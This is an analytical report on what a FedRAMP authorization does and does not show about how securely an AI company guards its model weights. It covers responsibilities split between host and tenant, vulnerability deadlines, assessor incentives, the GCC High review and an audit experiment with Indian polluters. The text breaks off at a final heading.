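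FedRAMP has loosened its requirements for suppliers that lack an authorization. Its April 2025 draft would have put in scope every aspect of such a supplier's service that handled or was likely to affect federal information. The 2026 rule requires the provider to document how and why it uses a third-party resource and what it does to limit the possible harm. An authorized service can therefore depend partly on a supplier that no FedRAMP assessor has examined. The September proposal is stricter for the future 20x Class D and would require services to use suppliers certified at Class B or above and run on a Class D host.

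### Where the split is written down

In a Rev5 package, the control implementation summary lists every control and its owner, and the customer responsibility matrix sets out what customers must do for the controls they share or own. A typical matrix entry is a sentence or two long. Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet*, which covers an online mapping service, requires customers to manage their own users and login credentials (IA-5) and to back up user-level information in the resources they deploy (CP-9). For CP-8(2), on single points of failure in telecommunications, Esri writes only that customers can inherit the control.

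The 2026 rules move some of this into a new document. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), a Rev5 provider must summarize how it meets each control, including any inheritance from another cloud service. This becomes mandatory for new Rev5 authorizations in January 2027 and starts to apply to existing ones in August 2027. FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration* has required Rev5 providers since March 2026 to give customers guidance on configuring the service securely, in addition to the matrix. Better instructions should help, since GAO found in 2019 that FedRAMP's own guidance on responsibilities was not always clear.

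According to *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, Cloud.gov, a platform that GSA runs for agencies' applications, is solely responsible for about 155 of the 323 Rev5 Moderate controls and shares another 98 with the customer agency. That leaves about 70 for the agency alone. The agency therefore has at least some work to do on roughly 168 controls, or 52%, even on a platform built to spare agencies as much work as possible. It has to reassess those controls, but it doesn't retest the inherited ones.

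These counts may be unreliable because they don't match cloud.gov's published percentages. The same guide says agencies can "inherit or share" about 60% of the controls, but the 155 inherited and 98 shared controls make up 78% of the 323. Another cloud.gov page, *Cloud.gov Compliance & Controls*, puts inherited controls alone at over 60%, but 155 out of 323 is 48%. An older page, *FedRAMP Authorized*, probably explains the mismatch. It counts 155 "fully or partially inheritable" controls out of at least 261, which comes to 59%. The old percentage, and perhaps the 155 as well, seems to have been kept when the baseline changed. If so, some of the 155 may be shared rather than fully inherited, and the customer would be responsible for more than the current guide implies. Customers should use the control-by-control summary instead of the headline percentage.

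### Weights on an authorized cloud

Suppose an AI company keeps its weights on virtual machines and storage rented from an authorized infrastructure cloud. GSA's *Cloud Security* explains that the division of duties between provider and customer depends on the type of service, and that infrastructure cloud customers keep many of them. According to Elevate Consult, a consultancy, Amazon secures the hardware, software, networking and facilities that run its services, and the customer secures its own content, applications, identity settings and data.

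The table applies that kind of split to eight safeguards that matter for the weights. The details vary between clouds, and the host's responsibility matrix would specify them. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps customers apart.

| Safeguard | Who is responsible | What the host's authorization is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Building access | Host | Security at the data centers in scope, but not at the AI company's offices |
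| Hypervisor patching | Host | The host fixes known flaws; the AI company still patches the operating systems it installs |
| Encryption keys | Shared: the host runs the key service and the AI company decides who may use each key | The key service works as documented; nothing about who can decrypt the weights |
| Administrator accounts | Each for its own | Control over the host's administrators only |
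| Outbound traffic limits | Shared: the host supplies the firewall and the AI company writes the rules for its own machines | The firewall works; nothing about whether the rules would stop a large transfer |
| Logging | Shared: the host logs its own systems and supplies tools, and the AI company logs and reviews activity on its machines | The host's own monitoring; nothing about whether anyone reads the AI company's logs |
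| Staff vetting | Each for its own | Screening of the host's staff only |
| Software build systems | Each for its own code | How the host builds its software; nothing about the AI company's code |

The host is solely responsible for only two of the eight, but both are important. A government could bribe a data center technician, or rent a virtual machine and try to break through the hypervisor into another customer's. An AI company could do little about either, and its host probably handles both better than most companies could on their own. The authorization is decent evidence of the host's security against both, except where the attacker uses an undisclosed hypervisor flaw.

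Now suppose the attacker phishes an engineer at the AI company whose account can read the weights. The attacker logs in and requests the files. The host's key service decrypts them because the account has permission, and the host's network lets them out because the AI company never set a rule to block the transfer. The attacker now has the weights, even though every control the host is responsible for worked as designed. The attack's success depends on the controls in the AI company's portion of the table, which cover who can decrypt the weights, how much data can leave, and whether anyone is monitoring.

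### Mistaking the host's authorization for the tenant's

A company that has never had a FedRAMP assessment can truthfully say, "Our model weights are stored on FedRAMP High infrastructure." That statement is useful information about building access and hypervisor patching. For the other items in the table, it shows only that the company has access to good tools. FedRAMP (2026) recommends that providers explain the security settings that only privileged accounts can change, but it has no authority over an ordinary commercial customer that ignores the explanation. Some federal customers also fall short on their own duties. GAO reported in June 2026 that four agencies varied in how well they carried out three key cloud security practices.

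The statement also needs checking because the host's authorization may not cover the systems that hold the weights. It may cover a government region while the company keeps its weights in a commercial one, or the company may use a newer service that isn't on the certified list. If the same engineers run both regions with the same software, the authorization is still some evidence about the commercial region, though how much is hard to tell from outside.

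A tenant with its own authorization is in a much better position, because an assessor has tested its share of the controls for the systems in scope. Under 20x, the tenant must also show that it persistently compares its use of the host's services with the host's security guidance. This FedRAMP indicator is aimed at misconfigured cloud accounts.

### Mistaking the government product for the research systems

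FedRAMP assessors test only the systems that serve agencies. The model weights on those systems came from a training cluster, and researchers may load the same weights every day on machines that no FedRAMP assessor has seen. A stolen copy is equally useful wherever it came from, so a thief will target the system that is easiest to steal from.

As a hypothetical example, if a nation-state has a 1% chance of stealing the weights within a year through the government product and an independent 10% chance through the research systems, its total chance is 10.9%. Making the government product perfectly secure would lower the total only to 10%. In practice, the research systems would probably also be weaker, because research is easier when many people can load the weights, change the code and try things quickly.

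The authorization still provides some information about the research side, because the two sides share people and systems. FedRAMP's Rev5 template requires providers to label where each control comes from. The labels include one for controls from the corporate network, one for controls specific to the assessed system, and one for hybrids. If the company screens all its staff the same way, or uses one login service for everything, an assessor who tests those controls for the government product also learns something about the research systems. Testing a control specific to the government product, such as a firewall rule on its servers, reveals little about them.

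Anyone with access to the package can therefore pick out the controls with the corporate label and ask the company which of them also apply wherever its researchers keep the weights, rather than accept or dismiss the authorization as a whole.

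## What happens to known weaknesses after authorization?

A service can have known flaws and still receive a FedRAMP authorization. Vendors and researchers disclose new flaws in common software all the time, so a large cloud service will have some waiting for a patch on almost any day. If FedRAMP allowed no known flaws, agencies would have nothing to use. Rev5 therefore bars only open High risks. According to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, the provider must list the rest and plan to deal with them. An agency with less tolerance for risk can demand more fixes before it signs.

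FedRAMP is changing what the provider must do with that list after authorization. The old Rev5 process relies on monthly scans and gives providers 30 to 180 days to fix weaknesses. Its replacement, which covers both Rev5 and 20x, sets shorter deadlines and becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026.

### The Rev5 list of open weaknesses

The Rev5 list is a spreadsheet called the plan of action and milestones, or POA&M. Each entry has an identifier, the scan or test that found the weakness, and a plan for fixing it. If the provider is waiting for another company's patch, the entry also names the product and the date the provider last asked about the patch. FedRAMP (2025) forbids providers to group different flaws in one entry, so they can't list many separate flaws under a general label such as "outdated software".

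The provider has 30 days from discovery to fix a Critical or High risk, 90 days for a Moderate one and 180 days for a Low one. The initial rating normally comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale that rates a flaw without considering where it sits in a particular service. Providers can therefore ask for exceptions, which FedRAMP calls deviations. FedRAMP treats vendor dependencies similarly, though they are not formally deviations.

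| Label | When it applies | Who must agree | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | The scanner reported a flaw that isn't there | The assessor or an agency official | It moves to the closed list |
| Risk adjustment | Other safeguards make the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful | The assessor or an agency official | It gets a lower rating, and so more time |
| Operational requirement | A fix would break the service, or the vendor won't offer one | The assessor or an agency official; not available for High risks | It stays open, and the provider reassesses it periodically |
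| Vendor dependency | The vendor has not yet released a fix | Nobody | It stays open, with monthly checks; the provider must bring a High risk down to Moderate within 30 days |

All four are reasonable. A provider can't install a patch that doesn't exist, for example. But operational requirements and vendor dependencies have no final deadline, so a weakness can remain for years while the provider follows the rules. FedRAMP doesn't allow operational requirements for High risks, but a provider can add safeguards, get the rating lowered to Moderate, and then apparently keep the flaw. Assessors review deviations and vendor dependencies once a year, which should catch the least justified ones.

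The POA&M also leaves out many recent flaws. Since a 2018 revision of FedRAMP's *CSP POAM Template Completion Guide*, providers have had to add scan findings only once they are overdue for fixing, so a High flaw found by a scan 29 days ago need not appear. The raw scan files would show it, but under the 2025 rules a provider has to upload those only if its agreement with an agency requires it. In March 2026 FedRAMP proposed making Rev5 providers share monthly scans with all their agency customers unless they adopted the new vulnerability process. Anyone reading an old POA&M would need the scans too to see these recent flaws.

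### Monthly scans, yearly tests and changes in between

Under Rev5 continuous monitoring, the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases every month, then uploads an updated POA&M and machine inventory for agencies to review. FedRAMP lets a provider scan a random sample of servers built from the same image if an assessor vouches for the sample and the agency approves, but it recommends scanning everything that outsiders can reach. If supposedly identical servers give different results, the provider has to explain the difference to the agency, which helps detect machines that someone has altered.

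Every year after authorization, an assessor tests a core set of controls and any others affected by recent changes, and checks that weaknesses marked as closed are actually closed. The remaining controls need testing only once every three years, so a company with a current authorization may have controls that no independent party has tested for almost three years.

Between assessments, the rules for changing a service depend on the kind of change. Routine patches and extra servers need no approval. Larger changes need a security impact analysis, an assessor's test and an agency official's approval. FedRAMP calls these larger changes "adaptive" or, if they are more drastic, "transformative". A new AI feature that uses federal data in a different way is transformative. Adding a model to an AI service the agency has already approved is adaptive, provided it doesn't expose federal data to new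 services.

FedRAMP's change rules make sense for protecting agency data, but they don't account for changes in the value of model weights. When an AI company replaces last year's model with a far more capable one, its weights become much more attractive to a foreign government, even if the data flows and software stay the same. FedRAMP would treat that as a fairly ordinary change. The rules don't require anyone to check whether security that was adequate for the old weights is adequate for the new ones.

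### From a warning to revocation

If a Rev5 provider falls behind, an agency can take increasingly severe steps:

1. **Detailed finding review:** the provider must report the cause of a problem and how it will fix it.
2. **Corrective action plan:** the provider must analyze the root cause and commit to a formal plan with dates.
3. **Suspension:** the agency suspends its authorization to operate and may stop using the service.
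4. **Revocation:** the agency withdraws its authorization and moves its data elsewhere.

FedRAMP suggests a detailed finding review when a provider has at least five high-risk flaws more than 30 days old, and a corrective action plan when they are more than 60 days old. For moderate-risk flaws, it suggests a review when there are at least ten at 90 days and a plan at 120 days. A provider could therefore leave four high-risk flaws overdue for months without meeting these thresholds. Agencies can also set their own thresholds, and an official who finds a problem may decide only to monitor the provider more closely.

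Each agency is responsible for its own monitoring, and the agency that first sponsored a service has no duty to monitor it for the others. For these authorizations, FedRAMP checks that the yearly package is complete and includes a recommendation to continue, and that the Marketplace shows the right status. FedRAMP used to do its own continuous monitoring of services, but MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that it planned to wind this down after sharp staff cuts. That leaves agencies to read the monthly reports, and ProPublica found that many agencies lack the staff for thorough reviews.

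Providers appear to rarely lose their authorization for slow patching. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 20 public notices that FedRAMP issued between February and December 1, 2026 announces such a revocation. Agencies can withdraw their own approvals without a FedRAMP notice, so some cases may not appear there. But if providers with poor patching usually keep their authorizations, then still having one is weak evidence of how well a company patches.

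In 2026, FedRAMP came closest to a mass revocation over unanswered email. Urgent messages about a government emergency directive had failed to reach many providers in 2025 because of badly maintained inboxes, so FedRAMP began testing whether providers would answer. In the March 2026 test, 80% did, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). By July, a provider could lose its authorization for failing the test, and 99% answered. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten services that had not, including a product from the security company Forcepoint, and said they would lose their status on August 5 unless they submitted a plan by August 4.

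Practice and better software at FedRAMP probably explain part of the improvement, but the threat of revocation likely helped too. If so, FedRAMP could probably also get providers to patch faster by enforcing its deadlines. It has at least made providers' problems easier to see. FedRAMP says that since July 2026 its Marketplace has shown which services are in remediation or under a corrective action plan, along with each product's certification history.

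### The 2026 replacement

FedRAMP abolished POA&Ms because they were "mostly used to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway", according to its guide to the 2026 changes. The guide gives no figures, so it's hard to know how common this was, but the old system's open-ended labels allowed it. A list of Accepted Weaknesses replaces the POA&M. FedRAMP also renamed continuous monitoring "Ongoing Certification", because most people had come to think that continuous monitoring just meant vulnerability scans.

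FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) defines vulnerabilities more broadly than the earlier process did, and includes a scanner that has stopped working or an out-of-date description in the package. Providers must look for weaknesses using appropriate techniques, such as penetration tests, threat intelligence and rewards for outside researchers. A Class C provider should check a sample of similar machines at least every three days, and a Class D provider every day.

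FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) then requires the provider to assess whether an attacker could realistically exploit each flaw, whether something sent from the internet could trigger it, and how badly exploitation would hurt federal agencies. A Class C provider should finish this assessment within five days of detection, and a Class D provider within two.

Whether a machine can be reached from the internet is a better test than whether it has a public address. In 2021, attackers could exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging tool, by sending text to a public server that passed it to vulnerable machines inside the network. Some of those machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they would still count as reachable under the new rules.

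The scale for harm to agencies runs from N0 (almost no chance of any effect) to N5 (a debilitating effect on several agencies). The table lists the deadlines for Class C, with Class D deadlines in parentheses.

| Rating and expected effect | Exploitable and reachable from the internet | Exploitable but not reachable | Not likely to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days (12 hours) | 4 days (1 day) | 16 days (8 days) |
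| N4: debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 4 days (2 days) | 8 days (8 days) | 64 days (32 days) |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 days (8 days) | 32 days (16 days) | 128 days (64 days) |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 days (24 days) | 128 days (96 days) | 192 days (192 days) |

For the worst flaws, these deadlines are much stricter than the old 30 days. But they start when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, not when it discovers it, and they can be met by reducing the flaw to a lower rating rather than fixing it completely. They are also recommendations, worded with "SHOULD", which according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) allows a provider to depart from a rule for a valid reason if it weighs the consequences and documents its decision.

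The deadline also depends on the provider's own judgment. If a Class C provider decides that an N4 flaw is not likely to be exploitable, it has 64 days instead of four. FedRAMP argues, probably correctly, that most flaws found by scanners are impractical to exploit. It also warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification. That threat is most effective after something has gone wrong, but an intelligence service that copies files quietly may leave no obvious sign that the provider misjudged a flaw.

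The ratings measure only harm to agencies, which is a bigger problem for anyone worried about model weights. A flaw might let an intruder read the storage holding a company's weights but not change anything or see any customer's data. The theft might be a disaster for the company and perhaps for national security, but the provider could reasonably rate the flaw N0 or N1. The table has no deadline for either rating. FedRAMP says only that providers should deal with such remaining flaws during routine operations, as they judge necessary.

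Flaws that expose agency data as well as model weights would get higher risk ratings. A company could also choose to quickly fix flaws that expose only the weights, but a good record of meeting FedRAMP's deadlines wouldn't show that it had.

### Accepted Weaknesses

A provider must label a flaw an "accepted vulnerability" if it has not fixed or fully mitigated the flaw within 192 days of evaluation, or does not intend to. A fully mitigated flaw still exists, but the remaining risk is negligible.

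The provider must report when and how it found each accepted flaw, how it rated the flaw, and why it accepts it. It does not have to give a date for the next improvement, as it must for other flaws. Leaving out the date is more honest than listing one in a POA&M that keeps moving, but it also removes some of the pressure to fix the flaw. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only accepted or overdue flaws rated above N2, and look at accepted ones mainly when the provider first adds them. An old accepted flaw with a low rating may therefore get no further review from anyone outside the company.

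For an outsider with access, the list of known weaknesses is still one of the more useful parts of the authorization package. The explanations matter more than the number of entries. "The vendor no longer supports this product and we replace it in March" is much more informative than a vague statement that the risk is acceptable.

### Which rules are in force

FedRAMP originally planned to make the new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security requirements for civilian agencies, ordered agencies to patch according to how exposed and exploitable a flaw is. FedRAMP (2026) responded by moving its date forward six months, and said the monthly scanning most Rev5 services still relied on was insufficient.

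Providers have been able to adopt the new rules voluntarily since July 4, 2026. From December 7 they must follow them to get or keep an authorization. Providers that aren't ready can keep their authorization until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to every agency. FedRAMP says it will revoke the authorization after that. In November FedRAMP announced that it would use its next email test to ask providers about their progress.

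FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* shows that many of the other rules have yet to take effect for existing Rev5 services. The rules on answering FedRAMP's messages and on secure configuration guides are already in force. New rules on significant changes and incident reports start in January 2027, with grace periods until June. The last grace period ends on February 1, 2028, and FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* says there will be no extensions. A provider that loses its authorization for missing one of these dates can regain it by showing that it now follows the rules.

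### One flaw under both systems

Both systems were available in September 2026, so they can be compared on the same flaw. Suppose a vendor disclosed a severe flaw in internet-facing software and released a patch on September 1, the day after two providers had each finished a scan. One provider was at the Moderate level under the old process, and the other was at Class C and had adopted the new rules. The flaw counted as High under the old system and N5 under the new one, and both providers used all the time they were allowed.

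| Step | Old Rev5 process | 2026 rules, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Next scan finds the flaw | September 30 | September 3 |
| Provider finishes evaluating it | No separate deadline | September 8 |
| First deadline for action | October 30: fix the flaw | September 10: reduce it below N5 |
| Time since disclosure | 59 days | 9 days |

A risk adjustment to Moderate would move the first provider's deadline to December 29. Under the new rules, a Class D provider would have had to act within about three days of disclosure.

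The comparison makes the new rules look a little better than they are, because the second provider has only had to make the flaw less harmful. If all the later deadlines run from the same evaluation, it should reduce the flaw to N1 by October 26, only four days before the first provider has to fix it completely. If the clock restarts after each reduction, the date is November 17. A provider would usually just install the patch, which completes every step at once. FedRAMP stresses that all these periods are maximums, and a well-run security team would hardly wait 59 days to patch a severe flaw on a public server.

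Attackers can exploit a flaw well before either deadline. They were exploiting Log4Shell on a large scale within days of its disclosure in December 2021. In the September example, an attacker who needed three days to build a working attack would have had 56 days to use it against the first provider and six against the second. If AI tools cut the three days to a few hours, the time available against the first provider would barely grow, but the time against the second would grow by almost half. Faster attacks therefore make the new process less adequate, though the old one was already far too slow. FedRAMP has partly anticipated this by requiring providers to assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw.

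Even a short delay in patching can give an attacker enough time to steal weights. A patch installed on September 10 also won't lock out an attacker who broke in on September 5 and created an account to get back in.

### What the monitoring would catch or miss

This kind of monitoring is good at finding known flaws and configuration drift, where settings no longer match what the provider intended. Both give attackers easy ways in, which state hackers use when they find them. A provider that fixes these problems promptly forces attackers to spend more time or use more valuable tools.

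Scanners can't recognize a flaw that nobody has disclosed, and no deadline applies until somebody finds it. The penetration tests and bug bounties in the new rules might uncover such a flaw in the provider's own code, but the provider decides how much effort to put into them.

An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need a software flaw, so the monthly report can look good while the attacker is logged in as an engineer. The intruder might show up in the provider's logs, which other controls require it to keep and review. But a Rev5 provider's regular monthly deliverables are a summary, scans, the POA&M, the inventory and requests for exceptions or changes. An agency would learn little from them about whether anyone has noticed unusual logins or large data transfers.

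The authorization may also not cover the build systems. Under the 2025 Rev5 guidance on containers, a common way of packaging software, the development and testing stages can be outside the authorization boundary. The provider must scan a container image before using it, but a scan for known flaws probably wouldn't detect a new backdoor that an intruder had added to the code.

FedRAMP learns of a patient intruder only if the provider detects the intrusion and reports it. The Rev5 rules give providers some incentive not to, because FedRAMP suggests that agencies open a detailed finding review when a provider has four or more incidents within six months. Frequent incidents can be a sign of poor security, but they can also mean that a provider is good at noticing intruders. A provider that detects no incidents will never reach the threshold, however poor its security is.

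## How reliable are assessors whom the provider pays?

A provider chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, and can hire a different firm next time. An assessor that reports many serious problems may delay its client's authorization and lose the following year's work. It could lose its accreditation for being too lenient, but only if somebody notices.

Rev5 assessors can be lenient without lying, because they decide how many servers to sample, how hard to push in a penetration test, and whether other safeguards justify lowering a risk from High to Moderate. Lowering a High risk matters a lot to the client, since an open one blocks a first authorization. Raw scan output leaves less room for judgment than a risk rating does, so who pays probably affects it less.

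GSA told ProPublica that there is no "inherent conflict of interest" in the arrangement as long as assessors are professionals who behave ethically and honor their contracts. This is nearly true by definition, because an ethical assessor is one who resists the incentive to please the client, but the incentive still exists. FedRAMP itself seems to have worried that assessors would not always report problems formally, since it encouraged them to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. GSA did not answer questions about this back channel, but said assessors should record problems as formal findings.

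### The safeguards

FedRAMP's founding memo, as quoted in FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, called for "consistent independent, third-party assessments". The table lists the main safeguards under the current rules, which apply to both Rev5 and 20x.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Limit as a check on leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A2LA accredits each firm and reviews it regularly | FedRAMP's rules don't call for anyone to repeat a sample of the firm's tests |
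| Separation from consulting | A firm may not assess a service within two years of advising on it | The firm may give general advice during the assessment |
| Performance standards | Testing must be accurate and complete, and "not influenced by provider demands" | Influence is hard to see in a finished report |
| Sanctions | FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan or revoke recognition; a second revocation is permanent | Somebody has to notice the bad work first |
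| FedRAMP's own review | Reviewers examine the package and can question both firms | The office has few staff and relies heavily on paperwork |

FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide* describes how sanctions worked under the older Rev5 process. An assessor with minor deficiencies had to meet with FedRAMP and submit a corrective action plan within 10 business days. If the problems recurred, FedRAMP labeled the firm "in remediation" on the Marketplace and held up the affected package until the director approved a formal plan. A firm that lost its recognition needed at least a year to regain it. These delays also hurt the firm's clients, so providers have some reason to avoid the sloppiest assessors.

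Reviewers can catch sloppy work more easily than lenient work. FedRAMP said that the poor testing that prompted its proposed personnel changes had led to multiple resubmissions of packages. Its reviewers were evidently sending bad work back, but the resubmissions don't show whether the errors tended to favor the clients.

Assessors on the program path no longer give an overall recommendation, so their clients have no single verdict to lobby for. FedRAMP instead expects the assessor to join its review alongside the provider and explain any concerns. An assessor reluctant to upset a client in writing may be just as reluctant in a meeting the client attends. FedRAMP's guidance also requires assessors to check that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of their summaries.

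### How GCC High got its authorization

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a suite of Microsoft Office 365 services for sensitive government work, including Exchange Online for email and Teams for meetings. In March 2026 ProPublica published an account of GCC High's nearly five-year FedRAMP review. The account is based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

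The Justice Department sponsored GCC High on the agency path. Microsoft hired the assessment firm Coalfire and later replaced it with Kratos. Justice evaluated the product itself, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and show how the system protects it. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Microsoft said it would be too challenging to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, which left out where the system encrypts and decrypts data. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail the reviewers wanted. One former reviewer said the team never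 got past Exchange.

A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both Coalfire and Kratos privately admitted that getting what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". According to the reviewer's account in ProPublica's April 2026 follow-up, both firms recommended the product anyway. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan.

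In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review, about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over more than three years. They had held 18 technical "deep dive" sessions but still lacked the diagrams.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's John Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of Justice and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High for Justice and was by then its chief information officer, supported him. Her department already depended on the product, and replacing it would have been costly. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions about GCC High.

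FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft directly. It got through only Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental issues, including problems with vulnerability scanning and with fixing flaws on time. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

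FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. The team wrote in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning of unknown risks. Agencies could use the product during the review, so each year of delay had made it harder to refuse authorization.

In 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department barred people who weren't US citizens from such work without a waiver. Justice officials learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan it gave Justice did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since stopped using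 China-based engineers on government systems.

*Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had also sent Microsoft a letter of concern about the same practice and was investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the program was "designed to comply with contracting rules" but exposed the department to unacceptable risk. Microsoft said the program was tightly monitored and had several layers of security.

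For model weights, the security plan's omission of engineers abroad may matter more than the missing diagrams, because a foreign government can pressure people who live under its laws. An assessor who checks a system against the provider's written plan could easily miss people the plan leaves out.

### The replies from Microsoft, Kratos and GSA

Bergin blamed the dispute over diagrams on FedRAMP. He said it had no standard for drawing them, so "there was always something missing". FedRAMP's recent ban on enforcing unpublished requirements, which it calls "ghost rules", supports him, because it suggests that unwritten demands were a real problem. But FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and other large providers reportedly supplied the detail. A missing standard also can't explain why the second team lacked confidence in the product after it had stopped asking for diagrams.

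In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public response, corporate vice president Lorimer (2026) complained of "flawed reporting" and called the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He said that Microsoft had listed the remaining issues in a POA&M, as is standard, and that agencies' chief information officers can get the complete package. The final review was not exhaustive, since it got through only two services, but Lorimer was also counting the work of Justice and the assessors. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it the finding about a lack of confidence.

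Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its own talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors extra training. Coalfire declined to answer questions. The private warnings are less certain than the parts of the story that come from emails, minutes and FedRAMP's written findings, because they are based on a former reviewer's account.

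GSA did not respond to ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had made "significant reforms" since the product arrived in 2020. Congress does not appear to have opened an inquiry into the authorization after the March article. FedRAMP published new rules for assessors in June, but the rules don't change who chooses or pays the assessors.

### How much one case can show

We can't infer from the GCC High case how often assessors are lenient with their clients. Reporters are more likely to investigate a review that went badly than one that went well, and ProPublica calls FedRAMP's decision highly unusual. Microsoft is also an unusual provider. It built the product partly on decades-old code, and agencies across the government were already using it before FedRAMP finished its review. A small company with one modern service and no federal customers would have much less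 leverage.

An AI company could gain similar leverage if agencies came to depend on its models before FedRAMP finished reviewing them. Price is no obstacle to quick adoption, since agreements announced in 2025 let agencies get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents, according to ProPublica.

The case shows that the safeguards can work much as intended and still not prevent a doubtful authorization. Both assessors were accredited, FedRAMP's reviewers noticed that information was missing, and FedRAMP disciplined Kratos, but the product still got its authorization with the reviewers' questions unanswered. Anyone with access to a package should look for a cover report or special conditions, because the authorization alone would not reveal doubts like these.

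The back channel is better evidence about assessors in general than GCC High is, because FedRAMP encouraged assessment firms as a group to use it. People who had worked with the program told ProPublica that the back channel uncovered problems the government might otherwise never have heard about. So at least some official reports probably left out assessors' concerns, though nobody has published a count.

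### When the provider deceives the assessor

A provider can mislead even an honest assessor. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at Accenture, over an alleged scheme to mislead agencies about the security of a cloud platform. The alleged scheme ran from about March 2020 to at least November 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). FedScoop reported that Hillmer oversaw the platform's assessments and continuous monitoring, and that at least six agencies, including the Army, were customers.

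Prosecutors allege that Hillmer hid deficiencies from assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told others to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. They also say she ignored warnings from a coworker and an outside firm that the platform didn't meet the required controls, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud* (2025).

Hillmer has pleaded not guilty to two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied her request for a more detailed statement of the charges, without deciding whether the allegations are true (*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*). Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

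If the allegations are true, having the government pay the assessors would not have solved the problem, because the assessors would have seen the same staged demonstrations. The 2026 rules may help more, since assessors following them must inspect the running system and trace important claims to reliable sources. A determined manager could still try to steer assessors away from the worst parts of the system.

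### An experiment with paid auditors

The best evidence on companies paying their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. The state had safeguards much like FedRAMP's. It recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify audit firms that filed false reports. It also made plants change auditors after three years, which FedRAMP's assessor rules don't require of providers.

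The sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
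4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were more accurate.

The researchers also had the colleges check some plants audited under the usual system, to find out how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures slightly below the limit, so that the plant passed without its figures looking suspiciously low.

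| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Passing an ordinary audit was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a plant complied. About 41% of plants met the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93%. Even if auditors passed every compliant plant, only 44% of the plants they passed were compliant, barely more than the 41% among all plants.

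Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. Plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped.

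### How far the experiment applies to FedRAMP

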